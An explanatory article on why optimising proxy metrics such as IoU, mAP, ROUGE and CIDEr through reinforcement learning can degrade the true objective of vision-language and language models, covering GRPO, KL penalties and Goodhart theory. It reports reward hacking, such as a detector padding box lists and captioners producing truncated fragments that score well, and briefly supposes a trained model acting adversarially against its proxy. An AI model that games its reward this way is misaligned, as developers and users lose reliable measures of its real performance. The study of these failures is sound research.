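# Over-optimising a proxy metric when multimodal models are fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

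## What is a proxy metric, and how does reinforcement learning train a model on one?

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure and try to improve in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and waiting times are a proxy for hospital quality. AI developers depend on proxies because they must score every answer a model produces during training, often millions, and people cannot carefully judge that many.

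Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. Developers often finish training them with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the *reward*. It is a *verifiable reward* if a fixed rule computes it from a known correct answer, with no learned judge involved. The developers' *true objective*, meaning what they want from the model, is broader. For example, they may want a model that finds any object a user describes in any photograph, and that can still read a sign or count the people in a queue. They usually measure only part of this. To check the proxy, they can use a *gold measure*, which is a more expensive measure that they trust more and keep out of training, such as people's judgements of whether the model found the right object.

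### Boxes written as text

A vision-language model gives an object's location as text. The prompts in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, request the coordinates of every matching object in JSON, a text format for structured data. A typical reply contains four numbers, such as 120, 340, 480 and 900, for the left, top, right and bottom edges of a rectangle called a bounding box. Coordinate formats differ between model families. *BOP-Refer* (2026), a benchmark for locating objects in single images, uses a scale from 0 to 1000 for Qwen models, regardless of image size. It uses the same scale for Google's Gemma but puts the vertical coordinate first, and it uses pixels for GPT and Claude. In every case, the model produces the coordinates one token (a word, part of a word, or a digit or two) at a time, just as it produces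 a sentence, and a program then extracts the numbers from the reply.

To score the box, the program compares it with one that a human annotator drew. The usual score is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

IoU runs from 0, for boxes that don't overlap, to 1, for a perfect match. If two 10 by 10 boxes are offset sideways by 5 units, they share a strip 5 wide and 10 high, with an area of 50, and together they cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150. Their IoU is 50/150, or 1/3, even though half of each box lies inside the other. Quite different mistakes can get the same score, since a box that lies wholly inside the correct one and fills a third of it also gets 1/3.

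IoU compares only one pair of boxes, so for tasks such as finding every dog and every bicycle in a set of pictures, researchers use mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box of the same category passes some threshold, often 0.5, and no earlier prediction has been matched to that true box. For each category, the scoring program goes through the predictions from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision summarises the curve of precision against recall in one number, and mAP is the mean of those numbers over all categories.

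### Imitation and reward

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model to reproduce example answers. The model is best thought of as a *policy*, a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input. SFT raises the probability of each token in the example answer, given the tokens before it.

The SFT loss is not well suited to coordinates because it depends only on how much probability the model gives to the right digits. If the correct value is 0.88, probability given to 0.85 is penalised as much as the same amount given to 0.58, although 0.85 is nearly right. *Structuring GUI Elements through Vision Language Models* (2025) raises the same objection to scores based on matching text, which put 0.58 and 0.85 at an equal distance from 0.88. *Hi-Token* (2026) therefore adds a reinforcement-learning stage after SFT, with IoU as part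 of the reward, so that the feedback depends on geometry.

Reinforcement learning does without the example answer as something to copy. The model writes answers of its own, and the reward determines which of them become more likely. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek put the two methods into one formula. Leaving out some notation, each update to the model is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} w_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

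Here *q* is the prompt, *o* is an answer with |*o*| tokens, and π is the policy with parameters θ. The gradient (the ∇ term) is the direction to move the parameters to make token *t* more likely, and *w* is a weight. In SFT, people selected the answer and the weight is always 1, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates the answer and the weight depends on the reward, so it can be large or small, positive or negative.

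SFT also optimises a proxy, similarity to the examples, but someone chose the answers it reinforces. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores well, including answers no one would have written or accepted. Developers take this risk because the method often works. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model of roughly 3 billion parameters to find the object that a phrase describes, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. The reward was the IoU between the correct box and the model's box, plus a smaller check worth 1 or 0 on whether the reply followed the required format. On a harder test outside the training data, where the phrases require general knowledge (such as which player is the goalkeeper), the reinforcement-learning version scored 63.16 and the SFT version 54.82.

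### One step of GRPO

Shen and colleagues used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers. The DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 per question, Shen and colleagues 8. A program scores each answer, and the algorithm converts the scores into *advantages*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

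Suppose the group has four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. Here the average squared difference is 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224.

| Reward | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
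| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

(Some software divides by one less than the number of answers when it averages the squares. The advantages then come out at ±1.16 and ±0.39, with no change in their order.)

Training then adjusts the parameters so that the two answers above the mean become more likely and the two below it less likely. A clipping rule limits this adjustment by removing any gain from moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio in the rewarded direction. The model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a model reasons badly but happens to produce a good box, training reinforces the bad reasoning too.

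Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second neural network, about the same size as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, which saves a good deal of memory.

An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If all the answers to a prompt score the same, the reward doesn't push the model at all on that prompt. Rewards of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 produce the same advantages as those in the table, so a difference of 0.02 IoU between neighbouring answers can push the model as hard as a difference of 0.2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, along with a proposal to drop the division. Without the division, however, a hard question with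 a few successes among many failures counts for less, and those rare successes may be worth learning from.

### The KL penalty

Nothing in the reward keeps the model close to where it started. Many developers therefore add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model, usually the model as SFT left it. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

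$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid q)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is computed by sampling answers from the policy under training, dividing each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is 0 if the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference model would rarely give. GRPO multiplies the divergence by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the quantity that training maximises.

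The software estimates the divergence one token at a time, as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.25 and the policy gives it 0.5, then ρ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, which makes the deduction for that token about 0.0077.

The penalty depends only on distance, so it discourages a useful change in the model's behaviour as much as a harmful one of the same size. It is also optional. Shen and colleagues set β to 0.04 for finding a single object and to 0 for detecting many, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory.

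### Goodhart's law

The worry that a number stops being informative once people use it to guide decisions is older than the fine-tuning of models by reinforcement learning, and its best-known statement comes from central banking. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped show that the amount of money people held in Britain had a stable relationship to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used that finding to argue that it could manage the money supply through interest rates, without direct limits on bank lending. Britain removed these limits in 1971. Within about two years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which was growing far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. McIntyre (2000), citing a reference book, attributes part of the trouble with such rules to how easily financial institutions can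 devise new types of asset.

Goodhart stated his law, partly as a joke, in *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. His original formulation was that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in 1976 and lists it as the first reference to the law.

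The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. The sentence is on page 308, according to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship. Strathern's article cites Keith Hoskin, who wrote in a 1996 work on accountability that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training language models, mistakenly credits the popular wording to Hoskin. Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell's law, a closely related formulation, arguably came before Goodhart's.

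Goodhart's original wording is more useful for reinforcement learning. A developer may well observe that, among the answers of the *base model* (the model before reinforcement learning), people find the boxes with higher IoU more helpful. This statistical regularity holds for the answers this model happens to give. Training on IoU applies pressure that changes the answers, and the regularity may or may not hold for the new ones. Goodhart wrote only that regularities *tend* to collapse, and sometimes they survive. For example, the DeepSeek researchers confined the reinforcement-learning stage to questions related to two English sets of maths problems, and their model also improved on CMATH, a Chinese set, from 84.6% to 88.8%.

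### Four failures that look alike

A model can be worse after training than its score suggests for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. The most familiar is overfitting, in which the model memorises its training examples, so its score improves on them but gets worse on new examples of the same task. For instance, an overfitted model might reproduce the correct boxes for its training photographs but miss the objects in new ones. The metric may still be good, and testing the model on new photographs is enough to expose the problem.

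New photographs help much less against reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the intended task. Shen and colleagues saw this when they rewarded a model for object detection with mAP and it began listing redundant boxes. Extra boxes could go unpunished on any photograph, new or old. The team changed the reward by multiplying mAP by the number of true objects divided by the number of predicted ones, capped at 1. A model that lists twelve boxes for three objects then keeps only a quarter of its score.

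Over-optimisation is training on a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced it under controlled conditions with reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones on its labels, and then optimised a language model against a small one. The large model's score, their gold measure, rose and then fell, while the small one's kept rising. Lambert calls this a measurement problem rather than a failure to generalise, because the model does get better at the proxy, even on held-out prompts. Reward hacking, which means earning the reward through some trick, can cause over-optimisation, but the two scores can also diverge when no trick can be identified.

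Forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities because training changed the model, can happen without any reward. In one experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens of computer code and then solved 25.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. After ordinary training on a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics, its maths had improved a great deal, but it solved only 12.2% of the HumanEval problems, the same as before it had seen any of that code. A model trained on code and mathematics mixed together avoided this loss and solved 29.3%.

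All four problems can occur in a single run. A detector could memorise its training photographs, pad its lists with extra boxes, keep training past the point where this makes it more useful to people, and lose some of its ability to read text, all while its reward rises. Forgetting is probably the easiest to misdiagnose. If a model gets worse at counting after training on IoU, the cause could be the IoU reward or simply training on boxes. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison run with the same data and a different reward.

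## Why can pushing a proxy higher make the true result worse?

Training on an imprecise proxy can still improve the true result. If IoU were just a noisy measure of how useful a box is, training on it would waste some effort but still produce better boxes. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why the true result would fall, and theorists have proposed several other causes.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

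Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* variant, which affects every inexact measure, choosing the option with the highest score also selects for the error in that score. Suppose a program picks the best of a hundred candidate boxes by their IoU with one annotator's box, which was accidentally drawn a few pixels too far left. The chosen box will tend to be a little too far left as well.

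The *extremal* variant occurs when the proxy tracks the true goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. If most of the base model's boxes have an IoU between 0.3 and 0.8, a higher IoU in that range probably means a more useful box. The difference between 0.93 and 0.97 may depend only on whether the annotator included the tip of a dog's tail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

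In the *causal* variant, the proxy correlates with the goal without causing it, so raising the proxy may not improve the goal. For example, a model might write longer descriptions and draw more accurate boxes when photographs are sharp. If a developer notices this correlation and rewards length, the model will write long descriptions of blurred photographs too, but its boxes may be no more accurate. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for text: if more informative answers are both longer and better, optimising against a reward model that relies on length will make answers longer without improving them.

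The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with different aims. If a labelling company earns more when its boxes agree with a model's, it can copy the model's boxes, and its labels can then no longer be used to check the model. A model in training could in principle also be the second party. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. The detector that padded its lists under an mAP reward didn't need a strategy, because training reinforces padding once a padded list happens to score well.

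### Picking the best of a hundred

In the regressional case, suppose each candidate has a true quality and an error, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the proxy is their sum. The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest proxy score among 100 candidates averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of that score is quality.

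| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As selection gets harder, the winner's quality rises only half as much as its proxy score, so the proxy overstates that quality by more and more. But quality still rises, and selecting harder never makes the result worse.

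That depends on the error being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same sum and finds only a weak effect for normal errors. If the error follows a power law, which makes extreme values far more common, and has a thicker tail than true quality, the two become negatively correlated among the top scores. The highest scores then come mostly from extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for independent errors with a sufficiently heavy tail. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates, so in the limit selection is no better or worse than choosing at random.

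### Two skills, one budget

The true result can fall below its starting point only if there is a trade-off. Suppose a model divides a fixed budget of 10 between two skills, locating objects (*x*) and reading text (*y*), so that *x* + *y* = 10. Its true value is √*x* + √*y*, so each skill has diminishing returns. The proxy counts only *x*.

| Locating (*x*), also the proxy | Reading (*y*) | True value |
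| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At the start, moving a little budget from reading to locating adds twice as much value as it removes. At (8, 2), the same move removes twice as much as it adds. The proxy rises steadily throughout, so it can't be used to detect that the true value starts to fall after 5. A model that started at (5, 5) would lose value from the first step.

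Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes, more of each is always better, and a constraint forces trade-offs among them. The proxy covers only some of these attributes. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This may be tolerable if the omitted attributes matter little, so a second theorem gives the conditions under which the person is sure to end up arbitrarily badly off. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example above, the loss stops at 3.16 because reading can't fall below zero.

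In this model, trade-offs typically become harmful because returns diminish or because each further gain uses more of the budget than the last. If the true value were 2*x* + *y*, putting the whole budget into locating would be the right choice. Economists have long studied this kind of distortion. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits Holmström and Milgrom (1991) with the basic result that agents shift effort towards measured tasks, and applies it to AI.

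Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the constraint and don't derive it from anything about neural networks, so skills in a network may not compete like this. Possible replies to a prompt do compete, because their probabilities add up to 1 and making one more likely makes others less likely. A reply with a length limit also can't use the same tokens for both coordinates and description. Two tasks share the same parameters, but training on one can damage the other, leave it unchanged or improve it. The DeepSeek model lost programming ability, but mixed training avoided this, so the loss looks more like the result of too little continued practice than of too little room in the network. The budget argument is therefore a good reason to measure reading after training on boxes, but it doesn't justify predicting that reading will have declined.

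### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy while lowering the expected true reward. This covers more than reward hacking in the usual sense, because the definition doesn't require a trick or a flaw.

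One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no plan can score higher than another on the proxy while being worth less. If it counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), even though it is worth less. Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the proxy counts.

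The robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A language model gives different answers with different probabilities, and that changes the result. Consider a reward of 1 for any box with an IoU above 0.5 and 0 otherwise:

| Answer | Reward | True value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate box | 1 | 1 |
| Loose box around the right object | 0 | 0.6 |
| Box around the wrong object | 0 | 0 |

This reward gives the loose box and the box on the wrong object the same score, though it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this merging of different behaviours under one score as a basic source of reward hacking, including for verifiable rewards. A cautious model that always gives the loose box has an average reward of 0 and a true value of 0.6. A riskier model that gives the accurate box 40% of the time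 and the wrong object 60% of the time has 0.4 for both. Moving from the cautious behaviour to the riskier one therefore raises the reward but makes the model less useful.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable, meaning that no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward, only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A policy's expected reward is an average weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If those weights can shift freely, then outside those two cases some shift raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy or nearly deterministic.

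For a finite set of policies, however, there are always useful, unhackable proxies that aren't equivalent to the true reward, provided that the policies don't all behave identically. This applies to a developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model, but the theorem doesn't identify a suitable proxy or show that IoU is one.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts pairs of policies that might never arise in training, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. They recommend optimising a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deploying it.

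### Hitting a wall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy harder eventually lowers the true reward. They used small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, and proxies at various distances from the true reward. As optimisation pressure increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That rate depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it is weak evidence of the rate for vision-language models.

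In one geometric explanation, each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side.

In a two-dimensional version of the problem, a model does two useful things in amounts *x* and *y*. Neither amount can be below 0, and *x* + *y* can be at most 10. The proxy is *x*, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, and training starts at (2, 2).

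| Position | Proxy | True value, *x* + 2*y* | Alternative true value, 2*x* + *y* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start (2, 2) | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Reaches the wall (8, 2) | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| End of the wall (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Once training reaches the boundary in this example, it can raise the proxy further only by reducing *y*, even though there are no diminishing returns. Whether this does harm depends on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the true reward is *x* + 2*y*, the angle is about 63° and the true reward falls as training moves along the boundary, whereas for 2*x* + *y* the angle is about 27° and the true reward keeps rising.

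Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule, for which the developer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the rule divides the proxy gain per unit of distance by the largest gain per unit that any direction could give. Training stops when this ratio is below sin θ for the next step. In the example, the ratio is 1 on the way to the wall and 0.71 along it. With a limit of 63°, sin θ is 0.89, so training stops at the wall. With a limit of 27°, sin θ is 0.45, so training continues to the end. A low ratio means that the step is nearly at right angles to the proxy, so it could reduce a true reward at angle θ.

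In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even though most such rewards would still be rising. It also fails if the developer sets θ too low. For a language model, estimating the distances would take a lot of computation, since the coordinates cover every possible text.

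### When the correlation breaks

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on the kind of regularity that Goodhart described. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. By this standard, the model with two skills could go as far as (8, 2), where its value is back at the starting level, without reward hacking, although it would be over-optimised from (5, 5) onwards.

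In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. When every car is driven as a human would drive it, higher average speed correlates with shorter journey times. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the slip roads onto a motorway, which keeps the motorway traffic moving fast while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the original correlation did not reflect how blocking a slip road affects journey times.

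The definition leads to a guarantee. For a policy that gives only answers the base policy could also give,

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each Δ is a reward's improvement over the base policy, and each σ is that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of a behaviour's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

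Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the subtracted term is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9 for the same proxy gain, the subtracted term is 1.8 and the bound is negative, so the true reward may still have risen but is no longer guaranteed to have done so.

The formula gives a reason to penalise χ² instead of the KL divergence. If an answer becomes a thousand times more likely, it contributes about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to the KL average but 999 to the χ² average, so χ² discourages strange answers much more strongly. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both on a language model, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the score from the base policy's 16.37 to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it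 to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The choice of penalty mattered far less than having one, since the difference between the two was smaller than the spread between KL runs.

### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can also fail completely when rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that a base model's answer earns a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. A new policy answers like the base model 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% it gives answers with rewards above 1,000, which the base model would produce once in a billion tries. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If the policy instead gives answers with rewards above a million, but only once in 100,000 answers, the average reward still rises by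 at least 10, and the divergence drops to about 0.0003.

With a light tail, for example a chance of *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, each of these changes to the policy would require a divergence of about 10. With the heavy tail, the divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed penalty coefficient rules them out. If the enormous rewards come from errors in the proxy, true quality stays about the same as in the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

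A bounded reward such as IoU, which can't exceed 1, rules out this particular failure. But abilities can still be neglected, as in the two-skill example, where the proxy never went above 10. Capping an unbounded reward can also do harm. If a share-trading program's rewards were capped, the size of any gain or loss beyond the cap would not affect its reward.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Even a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, for a KL divergence of more than 13.

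Gao and colleagues saw quality fall when they optimised against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the models' errors depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose a reward model is accurate about excellent and terrible answers but erratic about middling ones. Even if its errors averaged zero at every level of quality, the very highest scores would go to middling answers that it greatly overrated.

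### When is it safe?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for neglected attributes. One is to hold them constant while the proxy rises. If the model with two skills started at (2, 5), with 3 units of budget unused, it could raise locating to 5 without changing reading, and its true value would rise from 3.65 to 4.47. The other is to revise the proxy during training so that it always covers whatever currently adds the most value per unit of budget. This guarantees improvement only near the current state, and only if the optimiser doesn't lower omitted attributes needlessly.

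Weak optimisation is also safer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a much more general setting, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the proxy contains an extremely large amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some modest proxy can still improve on the status quo.

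The other guarantees all require the developer to know something about the true objective:

| Condition | Guarantee | What the developer must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does (Skalse) | No reversal | The true ranking of policies |
| Neglected abilities stay constant (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Proxy gains are true gains | Which abilities matter, and their current level |
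| The angle is at most θ, and training stops by the rule (Karwowski) | No fall during training | θ |
| The proxy correlates with the true reward, and the bound stays above zero (Laidlaw) | A result better than the base model | *r*, and how far the policy has moved |
| The error is light-tailed and independent of unbounded true quality (Kwa) | Quality grows as the KL penalty loosens | How errors relate to quality |

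The correlation *r* is probably the easiest of these to estimate, because people can rate a sample of the base model's answers before training starts. But the guarantee weakens as training makes the model's answers less like the base model's. Once it no longer holds, the developer needs new ratings of the trained model's answers.

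## What happens to language models trained on a proxy?

Researchers trained text generators on automatic scores years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and some of those systems also took images as input. Their results varied more than later summaries suggest.

### Early history: ROUGE, BLEU and CIDEr

Researchers began using reinforcement learning to optimise text metrics in about 2015, when language models were small networks that each did one job, such as translating or summarising news. The usual metrics count the words and phrases that a text shares with references written by people. Reinforcement learning can maximise such a count directly, which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can't do.

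Summarisation produced the clearest failure. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser in three ways: with SFT, with reinforcement learning on the ROUGE-L metric, and with a mixture of the two. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and ROUGE-L also takes their order into account. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

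| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone gave the highest scores and the worst summaries, many of which trailed off into fragments. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1 against 41.58 for the SFT version, but ended with "In" and "And" as separate sentences. Combining reinforcement learning with supervised training fixed the problem. The ROUGE-1 score in the paper's abstract, 41.16, is from the model the raters liked least.

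In translation, human ratings barely changed when the proxy score rose. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) refined an English-to-French system with a reward close to BLEU, the standard translation metric, while keeping a little of the original supervised objective. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters fluent in both languages scored the translations 4.46 out of 6 before this step and 4.44 after it. They saw only 500 examples and the BLEU gain was small, so the ratings could have missed a slight improvement. Google's researchers were still doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on the company's production data.

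CIDEr, the main metric for image captioning, compares a caption with several human captions of the same image and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) found that 46% of one CIDEr-trained model's captions ended in incomplete phrases such as "with a" or "on a". One such caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1, compared with the model's average of 101.8. Deleting these endings lowered the average by about 6%. The researchers then restricted a stronger model to word sequences that were common in the training captions, which eliminated the incomplete endings and lowered CIDEr from 105.7 to 102.0. In 1,000 comparisons, people preferred the restricted captions 400 times and the unrestricted ones 251 times, with 349 ties.

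Those raters never saw captions from SFT alone, so their ratings don't show whether CIDEr training did more harm than good. Other studies suggest that training on metrics helped. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) asked people to judge captions for 492 images. Only 38% of the SFT captions were rated better than "bad", and two models trained on combinations of metrics did significantly better, although neither used CIDEr alone. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) reports that, of the standard metrics, CIDEr gave the largest gains in human evaluation when used as a reward. However, its datasets had 20 to 40 human captions per video, compared with typically about five per image for the image captioners, and CIDEr becomes more reliable with more references.

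SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relationships mentioned in captions, correlated with human ratings of existing captions better than any other metric Liu and colleagues considered. But when they trained a model on SPICE alone, it produced captions like "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street", which continued in the same way until they reached the length limit. SPICE largely ignores grammar. This hardly mattered for captions written by people or by models trained to imitate them, but it mattered a great deal once SPICE was the only reward. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that a metric should give high scores to good captions and not to bad ones. SPICE meets only the first requirement, and correlation with human ratings of existing captions doesn't test the second.

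Fixing one flaw in a metric can lead models to exploit another. CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr, penalises captions of the wrong length. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) found in *CIDEr-R* that models trained to optimise CIDEr-D on datasets with long captions reached the right length by repeating words.

### The rise and fall, measured

Human ratings cost too much to collect throughout training, so these early studies mostly compared finished models. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure quality over the whole of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold measure. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as better. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time.

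For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial policy, whose average gold score is set to 0. The fitted constants *a* and *b* describe how much optimisation helps and how quickly the benefit wears off. The slope of the curve is *a* − *b* − *b* ln *d*. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, for example, the slope is zero when ln *d* = *a*/*b* − 1 = 1.5, so the gold score peaks at *d* ≈ 4.5. It returns to zero when ln *d* = *a*/*b* = 2.5, at *d* ≈ 12.2.

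| *d* | KL divergence | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
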